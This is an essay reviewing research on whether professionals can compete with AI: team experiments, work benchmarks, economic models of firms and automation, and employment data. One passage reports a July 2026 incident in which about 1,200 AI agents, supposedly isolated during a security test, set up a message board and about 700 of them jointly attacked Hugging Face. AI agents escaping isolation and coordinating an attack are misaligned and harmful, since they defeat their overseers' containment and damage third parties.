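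People could still improve on a chess computer's play well over a decade after Deep Blue. In *The Inevitable* (2016), the writer Kevin Kelly reports a 2014 tournament in which mixed teams of people and computers won 53 games and computers alone won 42. Computers have since become so strong that a person can rarely find a better move. Correspondence chess allows players to use computers, and nearly all its top-level games now end in draws. It is hard to say when the human advantage ended, because organisers mostly stopped holding mixed tournaments.

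The same might happen to lawyers and engineers, but chess suits machines unusually well. Its rules never change and every game shows who played better, whereas a client who wants a contract may not know what should be in it. In another respect, chess makes human partners look more competitive than they would be in a firm, because their time costs the team nothing. Suppose AI working alone earns a law firm $1,000 a day, and a lawyer who corrects its work raises that to $1,300. The firm gains by keeping the lawyer at $250 a day but not at $400. If one lawyer can correct the work of ten AI systems, the firm may also need only one lawyer where it used to need ten.

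### Experiments with people, AI and both together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 and compared each team of people and AI with whichever did better alone. On average, the teams did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but clear difference. They did better than people working without AI by 0.64 standard deviations. People therefore usually benefited from AI's help, but often didn't improve on what the AI did alone.

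The result depended on who was better at the task to begin with. Where people beat the AI, working together improved on the people's score by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI beat people, working together lowered the AI's score by 0.54. Two of the pooled experiments illustrate this, one on identifying birds in photographs and one on spotting fake hotel reviews. A trial with doctors by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, came out much like the hotel reviews:

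| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

People who know birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one, but people who detect fake hotel reviews barely better than chance are also poor judges of when to overrule the AI. In the diagnosis trial, 50 doctors worked through cases with or without GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The doctors who had it scored only two points higher than those who didn't, although GPT-4 did far better when the researchers gave it the cases directly. As AI improves, more kinds of work will become like detecting fake hotel reviews, which makes it less likely that teams of people and AI will keep outperforming AI alone.

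The experiments don't settle the matter, because in most of them a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Very few divided the work so that each side did what it was better at, as a firm presumably would. Doctors can also learn to use AI better. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Goh and co-authors gave 92 doctors cases about how to treat a patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone, so they no longer lowered the AI's score.

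Amateurs can lower an AI's accuracy a lot. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%. Some people left out symptoms, and some ignored a correct suggestion. A good doctor knows which symptoms to ask about, so professionals may add value partly by getting the right facts to the AI. The diagnosis trial couldn't measure this, since its written cases already contained the facts.

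*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of legal AI tools and practising lawyers by the testing company Vals AI. The AI tools answered research questions with 80% accuracy, against 71% for the lawyers, but the lawyers were nine points ahead on questions that needed judgement about context. The comparison included no teams of lawyers working with AI, but it suggests that a good team would let the AI do the searching and leave the judgement to the lawyer.

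Professionals may also misjudge whether AI is helping them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks, randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but professionals may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

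Even when people and AI work well together, some people can lose their jobs. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, found that one person with AI produced work as good as that of two people without it. This makes the person with AI more valuable, but a company that wants only a fixed amount of such work now needs half as many people.

### Tests of AI on whole paid jobs

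Most of these experiments used short exercises. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* instead tests AI agents on complete, real freelance projects. It consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and earned $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects for which a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

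When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the figure at 16.1%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, treats the rise as part of a race between automation and growth in what people do comparatively well.

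AI working alone still fails about five projects in six, so on this evidence most freelancers can compete with it. It may not be cheaper yet, either. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing for each project. If Fable 5 spent the full amount on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the average project earned the freelancer $633. Most projects probably cost less than the limit, and computing prices are falling fast.

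The client would also have to pick out the good results, a task to which people still add a great deal. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed, and somebody had to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for such checks and tuned it until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. People would therefore have rejected at least 65% of the projects the AI judge accepted.

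AI can do some of the reviewing. When the Center for AI Safety added a second agent to criticise the work and send it back for changes, the results improved. The AI judge could also distinguish better work from worse, since it ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it could not reliably determine whether the work was good enough, which a client needs to know.

Results on GDPval, a test from OpenAI, make professionals look much less secure. The test uses single pieces of work from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, and experts compare the AI's version with a professional's. When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in 48% of comparisons. By December the figure was 71%, and newer models may well do better. Imas and colleagues cite this range as evidence that AI already rivals experienced people on well-defined tasks.

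The two tests disagree partly because many freelance projects require AI to operate design, audio or video software, which it still does badly. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so a professional can't assume that a job is safe because it takes a long time. The models could finish hours' worth of coding or digital art in minutes, but couldn't transcribe music or test a video game as it was running.

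### Why success at a task is not success at a job

Errors add up when one task depends on another. Imas and colleagues cite tests in banking, consulting, law and medicine in which models succeeded at 67% of single tasks but only 24% of workflows with many steps. That drop is roughly what simple arithmetic gives, since an agent that gets each step right 67% of the time gets three in a row right about 30% of the time and four in a row about 20%. A person who catches mistakes between steps can prevent much of this loss, even if they would do each step worse than the AI.

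Someone also has to decide what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, think that progress on tests like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index will correlate with real usefulness. But they warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over a profession. For example, the Remote Labor Index leaves out any project that required dealing with the client. An architect may spend weeks learning that a family wants a bigger kitchen only because the dining room is dark, but the test starts after that work is done.

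The research organisation Epoch AI tried to include more of this work by testing AI on its own employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather the background and use the tools as an employee would. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In another test, none of six models, including newer versions of those two, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

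Eleven tasks at one small organisation are weak evidence about accountants or nurses, and a score of 65% can mean very different things depending on what is missing. If the missing third is formatting, the firm can keep a low-paid assistant to fix it in an hour. If it is the central argument of the article, the firm still needs an expert, because a researcher may have to start again.

These gaps seem to be closing in all kinds of work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers rate AI's performance on more than 6,000 written tasks from American jobs, and collected over 60,000 ratings. They found little evidence of sudden leaps in a few fields, and much more evidence of steady improvement in many fields at once. If this continues, professionals should see AI approaching their own standard some time before it gets there, though it can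 still displace them suddenly.

### When firms would shed people slowly, and when all at once

*Organizing Intelligence*, by two economists and a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, explains how professionals can compete with AI working alone. In its main example, each person has a score for coding, a score for writing and a score for coordination, meaning the ability to work well with others. A firm needs both coding and writing, so its weaker skill holds it back. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has an overall competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of these coders and of writers with the opposite scores averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. A team of these people can therefore beat an AI that is better overall than any one of them.

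Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. With m members and an average coordination of c, the example sets

output per member = competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

Adding members to a firm at first raises output per member, because they can divide the work, but later lowers it, because they spend more time keeping one another informed. At a coordination of 0.75, the best size is six members. As coordination approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, and above 1 a larger firm always does better than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues think AI might reach that level, since copies of one model can pass on everything they know and have no careers of their own to pursue.

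They also assume that competition leaves firms no profit, that the number of people is fixed, and that firms can run as many copies of an AI system as they like at a constant price. At first, AI is about as good as the average person. Everyone keeps a job, but the coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 because AI adds to supply and pushes prices down. When AI becomes better than everybody at coding and writing but no better at coordination, the coders' and writers' wages fall to 0.39, not far above the 0.25 at which they would stop working. People who are good at coordination then earn slightly more, 0.48, by running teams of AI. Many professionals hope to do this kind of work, but it pays poorly in this economy.

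Professionals who have moved from doing the work to managing AI are safe only until AI can coordinate well enough on its own. In one example, a single giant AI firm then takes over the large market, and some or all of the human coordinators lose their jobs. Coders and writers keep some work in a small market where the firm's size gives it no advantage.

Imas and colleagues then raise the lowest wage that people will accept to 1, the same as the price of an AI copy, and compare two ways AI might improve. In one, AI gets better at coding and writing inside a firm that already mixes people with AI. As both skills rise from 3 to 3.4, the firm steadily replaces its coders and writers, whose number falls from 4.58 to zero. (The model allows fractions of a person.) Because this change is gradual, workers and governments would have warning of it.

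In the other, AI's coding and writing stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. People work in human-only firms and keep their jobs until AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. Those firms then all disappear together, and the number of coders and writers with jobs drops from twelve to zero. By the formula, AI's output per member has risen by only about an eighth, from 12.2 to 13.7, but that is enough to catch up with the human firms' 13.8, and under perfect competition nobody buys from the more expensive firm.

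Whether professionals who use AI can compete with AI working alone depends on how a firm's output per member changes with its share of human workers. If people and AI are good at different things, mixed firms do best and people lose their jobs gradually. If they have the same skills but one is better at coordination, mixing them brings little benefit, so firms are either all human or all AI. The all-human firms close once AI produces more per dollar than people do at the lowest wage they will accept. An economy can shift from one pattern to the other as AI improves, so a gradual loss of jobs may speed up.

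For now, AI seems poor at coordination. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of AI agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks, and an estimate by Toby Ord that implies that doubling the number of agents raises output by only 39% to 60%. They note that the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They also mention an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a security test, set up a message board, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face together. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents were not doing what they had been told. But the fact that hundreds of agents joined in one attack suggests that human managers may not stay better at coordination for long.

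The sudden loss of jobs depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, a small increase in AI's ability can cause a large loss of jobs, but the model doesn't show how quickly this would happen, because it compares finished states of the economy and ignores the time it takes to move between them. Customers have contracts and habits that could slow the change, and new AI firms would need time to grow. Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios are not forecasts, and that regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI suppliers would probably prevent a single giant firm from emerging. The more useful warning is that if human firms are close to the threshold, an improvement in coordination too small for any standard test to detect could push them over it.

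### When AI agents compete for the same work

Professionals would also face the prices that AI agents set when they compete with one another. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance market with no people in it. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Agents' skill levels are hidden, but their reputations, which depend mainly on past work, are public. The platform ranks bids by reputation and price, giving more weight to reputation and adding a little randomness.

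Reputation makes it hard for newcomers to win work. In the main version, an agent's score is proportional to its reputation to the power of 0.6, divided by its price to the power of 0.4. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 would therefore have to charge about 35% less than one with 0.8 to get the same score. Human freelancers face this problem too, but a busy freelancer has to turn away clients, who then hire somebody else, while an AI agent can take on many jobs at once.

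Chiu and colleagues simulated a labour market with 100 agents that acted at random. When agents could take many jobs and all the jobs needed the same skill, the Gini coefficient of inequality between agents was 0.70. With 64 skills it fell to 0.24, because agents built reputations in different niches. A labour market with many specialities would therefore be harder for one system to dominate. However, agents in the simulation have to build their skills one at a time, while a real AI model can be good at law, coding and design at once.

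In a separate experiment, eight AI models competed with two simple automatic strategies. The most successful model took 15% of the market by bidding only 55% of what clients had budgeted. This was far from a monopoly, but the rules limited each agent to three of the sixteen jobs in each round. The claim that one AI system could monopolise a labour market comes from an argument by analogy in the paper's appendix. A software company, unlike a furniture maker, can copy its product for almost nothing, which is why a few companies dominate many kinds of software. Chiu and colleagues think an agent with a large lead in reputation could dominate in the same way, since every client would choose it and its rivals would never get the work they needed to improve. They suggest platforms could give lesser-known agents a better chance of being matched with clients.

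Unless there is a monopoly, competition between agents pushes prices down. Winning bids fell from 71% to 61% of the client's budget on average when the platform revealed the previous round's winning bids. AI agents have no rent to pay and no minimum wage, so a professional selling the same service might have to match a price that no person could live on. A monopolist could keep prices higher, perhaps just below what a professional with AI would charge. Some professionals might stay in business by charging less, but the monopolist could drive them out at any time by lowering its price.

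## What employment and company data show so far

If firms are replacing professionals with AI, it should eventually show up in payroll records. So far little has changed for workers as a whole, but young people hold fewer and fewer of the jobs in which AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Some of the most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do, and divided them into fifths. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, total employment at these firms rose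 by about 6%. Even in the most exposed fifth it rose by about 4%, which is hard to reconcile with widespread displacement.

Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the others, employment in the exposed occupations fell by 19%. This gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall among young workers comes to only about 1% of all jobs, because they make up less than a tenth of the sample and 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations.

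The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. This resembles the first stage of Drago and Laine's pyramid replacement, in which a company stops hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but not where it mostly helped users do the tasks themselves. One would expect this if AI reduces employment when it replaces people's work but not when it assists them, though conversations with one chatbot are a rough guide to how employers use AI.

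Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. In a longer sample starting in 2018, they found that young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. The difference shrank to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, which could be due to chance, when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. Something else that hurt graduate occupations may therefore explain much of the gap. But AI may be best at the written knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect.

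The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and employment trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The main sample also leaves out firms founded after it began. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses American data on established and new firms to argue that job losses show up before job creation. If new companies are hiring some of the graduates that established ones turn away, ADP's sample will miss some of that hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they warn that ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses.

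### Remote work as the rival explanation

The jobs that AI can do are largely the jobs that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that economists who measure only exposure to AI may therefore mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI. The paper covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. It compares occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure. For remote work, that is the difference between a construction carpenter and a financial analyst.

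Lambert and Schindler found that AI and remote work, considered separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior staff. When they included both in the same analysis, remote work kept its effect, while AI's shrank sharply and often disappeared. They argue that beginners working remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, which makes experienced recruits better value. Firms could solve that problem by managing remote staff better, but this would not help if AI had made beginners unnecessary.

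When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the 18-point difference they had found fell only to 15 points. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in jobs up to June 2026. If an accounting firm halved its hiring at every level, it would soon employ fewer young people, but the junior share of its hires would stay the same.

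Other evidence also favours remote work over AI as the explanation. Temple University's *Remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found that new workers earned less in occupations exposed to remote work but found no consistent harm in those exposed to AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

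The timing is a good reason to doubt that AI started the decline, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI has prolonged it, since the gap in the ADP data was still widening in 2026. Deming connects the two explanations in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. He argues that remote work split junior office jobs into routine pieces that a machine could read. In his view, AI is now taking over work that the pandemic had made easier to hand over.

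### Graduate unemployment

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) puts unemployment among recent American graduates at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, the rate has risen by 1.6 percentage points in three years. Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment in September 2026, which is compatible with a slow rise. In autumn, employers expected to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring they expected to hire 5.6% more.

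Recent graduates' unemployment problem began before many firms had AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that recent graduates were already more likely to be unemployed than other workers just before the pandemic, and that the gap has widened since early 2021. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. It takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause, because graduates are more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

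Rising unemployment among both graduates and non-graduates is weak evidence that AI is not the cause, because that inference assumes AI hurts graduates most. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds, in American survey data, that employment in AI-exposed occupations fell among young workers without a degree. The number of graduates in those occupations grew, but their unemployment rate also rose by 0.55 percentage points, so firms seem to have been both hiring and losing more of them.

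### Danish workplaces that adopted AI

Most of these studies infer the effect of AI from what it could do in an occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead asked workers whether they used chatbots. Their survey in late 2024 covered 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations such as accounting, law and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users. They ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2% in either direction two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

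Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also declined in Denmark, but the trend was the same whether or not workplaces encouraged chatbot use. This comparison is the closest existing test of the story of Companies A and B. If the workplaces that encouraged chatbots were outcompeting their rivals, they should have grown at their rivals' expense or needed fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference between the two groups in employment, wage bills, hiring or departures.

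The test has several weaknesses. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used them at work, so the test partly compares more use with less. Some firms may also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, and the test would count these firms as non-adopters. The pay and employment records end in December 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now. The revenue figures end in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard could not check whether adopters had won customers.

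Employers did change how people worked. Most chatbot users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and about 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots took on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Acemoglu and Restrepo would expect new tasks of this kind to support the demand for labour. But the tasks could be temporary, since firms may need more people while learning to use a technology than afterwards.

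### How much firms gain from AI

The United States Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023, when 3.7% said they used it. It changed the question in November 2025, so figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026 that adoption, measured with the same wording, had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. These figures don't measure how heavily each firm uses AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's business customers, attributes about half of the growth in use to firms that had already adopted it.

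Profits have not kept pace with adoption. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. If a rival's AI isn't adding to its profits, a company has less reason to fear that rival. But profits can also stay flat because competition is fierce. If every accounting firm cuts its costs by 10% and lowers its fees by the same amount, clients get the whole gain.

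*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software firm that was trying hard to gain from AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (batches of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review). The firm put no limit on the use of its AI coding tools. Using records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, the study compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI. It estimates the general trend from colleagues whose AI use didn't change at the same time.

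Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with practice. After ten months, pull requests had reached 2.09 times their earlier level. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. However, the developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and under the strictest comparison the gain was about 50%. The researchers regard this firm's results as closer to an upper bound than to an average, because few companies are so well prepared.

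The extra code also needed checking. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The firm later had to undo about the same share of changes as before, so code quality may not have suffered. But people were checking less of the work, and nobody had decided that they should. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken oversight in a similar way.

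Pull requests are also some distance from a finished product. The data on 100,000 GitHub developers, whose releases rose by only 30%, come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which finds that the gain gets smaller at each stage. Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. With all three kinds of tool in use (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), output compared with what it would otherwise have been was:

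| Stage | Times the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A doubling of pull requests, like the one at the company in He and colleagues' study, could therefore mean a much smaller increase in software that customers can use. Developers might also adopt a new tool just when a big project starts, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

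They explain the shrinking gain by the human work at each stage, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. In a standard formula with equal weights, which are chosen here for illustration, that gives

output = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where C is the code that AI supplies and H is the human effort spent reviewing and finishing it. If both start at 1 and C doubles, output rises by 21%. If C grows without limit, output still rises by only 26%, because people can't review the code any faster.

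### Whether adopters win customers and cut staff

If competition spreads AI in the way the argument requires, firms that adopt it should take business from their rivals and then employ fewer people for what they sell. One result that fits, reviewed in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), is Acemoglu and co-authors' finding that American firms using AI in 2016–2018 had higher productivity and lower labour shares than other firms. Company B would look like this, but so would a successful firm that happened to buy AI. *How Organizations Use AI* finds that public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise are larger, more valuable and spend more on research than those without it. If such a company was already growing by 10% a year and its rival by 2%, it would gain market share even if its AI had no effect.

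OECD work from 2026, cited in the same survey, found no link between the adoption of older, non-generative AI and rising market power. But where a few firms held most of the AI patents, sales were also more concentrated and markups, the margins of price over cost, grew faster. AI may therefore give more of an advantage to firms that develop it than to firms that use it. This is only a correlation, but it fits the fear that power will pass to AI's owners better than it fits the story of Companies A and B.

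Demirer and colleagues studied four online stores for apps and other software to see whether cheaper programming is helping newcomers take customers from established software firms. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in Apple's store, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. More of the new apps find hardly any users. The study doesn't cover software that companies buy for their own use, where price might matter more.

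*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) followed large American companies from 2016 to 2025. Outside the technology sector, the number of employees hardly varied with how far a company had adopted AI, and there was no large-scale contraction. The paper suggests that companies may be cutting some roles while hiring for others, or that the layoffs are still to come. Total headcount would look the same in either case, but the implications for bargaining power differ, because someone whose job disappears while the employer is hiring for other roles can at least apply for one of them.

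### Companies that blame AI for layoffs

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut staff and gave AI as the reason. A company may say this because it is true, but also because investors are likely to prefer a firm that has become more efficient to one that hired too many people or is losing business. The announcement alone therefore doesn't show whether AI replaced the workers. Suppose a company grew from 4,000 employees to 10,000 during a boom and then cut back to 6,000. AI might be doing the work of the 4,000 who left, or the company might never have needed them. An outsider could begin to tell the difference by checking whether AI has taken over particular tasks, whether the company serves as many customers as before, and whether it quietly rehires.

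Large cuts at a few companies can also give a misleading picture of the whole economy. In ADP's data, the rate at which people leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, even for young workers in exposed occupations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence from California that layoffs have been more common among graduates in exposed jobs.

Layoff announcements can also understate AI's effect, because a company that merely stops hiring has no layoffs to announce. SIEPR reports that personnel executives describe merging roles and avoiding new hires. If most displacement happens this way, a tally of layoffs blamed on AI would miss most of the jobs AI removed, in addition to counting some cuts it didn't cause.

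### What follows for more capable AI

These data come from a period when AI working alone still failed most freelance projects. The argument about existential catastrophe concerns AI that could do nearly all paid work, and economists have no data from a time when such AI existed. Good Morning America reports that the economist Jed Kolko considers the research so far inconclusive, and of limited use for prediction because the technology keeps changing.

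The finding that unlimited code adds little to output seems the most reassuring for workers, but it may also be the least durable, because it holds only while people have to review the code. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI was already taking over much of the review. If AI could also decide what to build and release the product, the 26% ceiling in the example would disappear. App store data suggest that demand for the software would still be a limit.

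Stable employment isn't strong evidence against the argument either, since the sudden closure of human firms that Imas and colleagues describe and the collapse in wages that Kulveit and colleagues describe would both come after a calm period. But calm isn't evidence for a theory that predicts calm before a crisis. The 19% gap among young workers wouldn't be strong evidence for such a theory either, even if AI had caused the whole gap, because earlier technologies also closed off some jobs to beginners while people as a whole kept their bargaining power.

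The data are more informative about the speed of change. A company with unlimited AI tools and a public target took ten months to double one measure of output, and most firms are less prepared. If more capable AI spreads through similar steps, governments will probably have years to respond to the displacement of professionals. This is less certain for AI that can reorganise a company by itself, because much of the delay so far has come from people learning to use AI.

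Comparing the sales, prices and staff of similar firms before and after they adopt such AI would test the argument better than looking at total employment. If adopters took customers from their rivals while employing fewer people, the argument's first two steps would have much stronger support. If adopters grew and hired more people, as successful firms usually have, competition would be spreading AI without making people unnecessary.

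## Whether firms would automate too far, and who could restrain them

A company that replaces its staff also takes wages away from people who buy things, so if every company did this, they would all lose customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that companies would carry on even if their managers saw the problem coming. Its model resembles the two bakeries that both open on Sundays, except that the companies lose sales instead of paying for an extra day's work.

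### How the trap works

In the model, an industry has N identical firms, each with the same number of tasks. A person does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a lower cost c, so a firm saves s = w − c on every task it automates. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and a constant k measures how quickly the remaining tasks get harder to automate.

Workers who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their pay from new work or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, while owners spend nothing on them. In lost sales, each automated task therefore costs the industry

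ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firm that automates the task keeps the whole saving but bears only its own share of the lost sales, ℓ/N. If it has already automated a fraction α of its tasks, automating slightly more is worth s − ℓ/N − kα per task. The firm continues until this reaches zero, at

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together, they would count all the lost sales and stop at

α = (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both lie between 0 and 1. Rivals' choices don't appear in the first formula, so a firm's best automation rate is the same whatever they do. A manager who foresaw the industry's losses perfectly would still automate just as much.

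In one of the paper's examples, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, k is 1 and there are seven firms. Automating a task then saves 0.7 and reduces the industry's sales by 0.35, of which each firm bears 0.05. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would maximise their joint profit. Workers' total income falls to about 55% of its original level, compared with about 76% if the firms had stopped at 35%. Owners are also worse off than if the firms had stopped at 35%, because each firm earns 0.016 more per task than it would if nobody had automated, instead of about 0.061 more.

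More competition widens the gap. A monopolist bears all the lost sales, so it doesn't automate too far. The gap is 17.5 percentage points with two firms and 30 with seven, and it stays below 35 however many firms compete. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst losses in industries with many small firms, such as customer support, rather than among the big technology companies.

### When every firm would prefer that nobody automated

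The seven firms in this example end up slightly better off than if none of them had automated. In a prisoner's dilemma they would end up worse off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that this happens when every task is equally easy to automate, so that k is zero, and the saving is smaller than the industry's lost sales but larger than one firm's share of them. Suppose that AI costs 0.8 instead of 0.3, which reduces the saving to 0.2. A firm's profit per task then changes as follows:

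| | The other six hold back | The other six automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm holds back | 0 | −0.30 |
| This firm automates | +0.15 | −0.15 |

Each firm gains 0.15 by automating, whatever the others do, but if all seven automate, each ends up 0.15 worse off than if none had. The firms could promise one another to hold back, but each would profit from breaking its promise.

This dilemma requires AI that is only slightly cheaper than people. If its cost fell back to 0.3, the saving would exceed the lost sales, and the firms would automate everything even if they decided together. When tasks differ in difficulty, the gap also disappears once AI is cheap and easy enough to use that full automation maximises joint profit. The argument about existential catastrophe concerns roughly this kind of AI. By then firms would have no shared interest in restraint, and the conflict would be between owners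 and people who live on wages.

### Which policies would change a firm's choice

In the model, a policy narrows the gap only if it changes what a firm gains or loses by automating one more task. A basic income gives everyone the same amount to spend whether or not a particular firm automates, so it raises profits without changing the rate of automation. A tax on profits doesn't change that rate either, because the rate of automation that earns a firm the most before a 30% tax also earns it the most after the tax. The capital tax that Trammell and Patel propose could spread the gains from automation, but in this model it would not slow automation.

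Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation a little, because they spend some of the money on the industry's products. But even if workers received all the profits, firms in the example would still automate 61% of their tasks. No firm would offer a share voluntarily, since it would get back only about seven cents in sales for each dollar it gave up.

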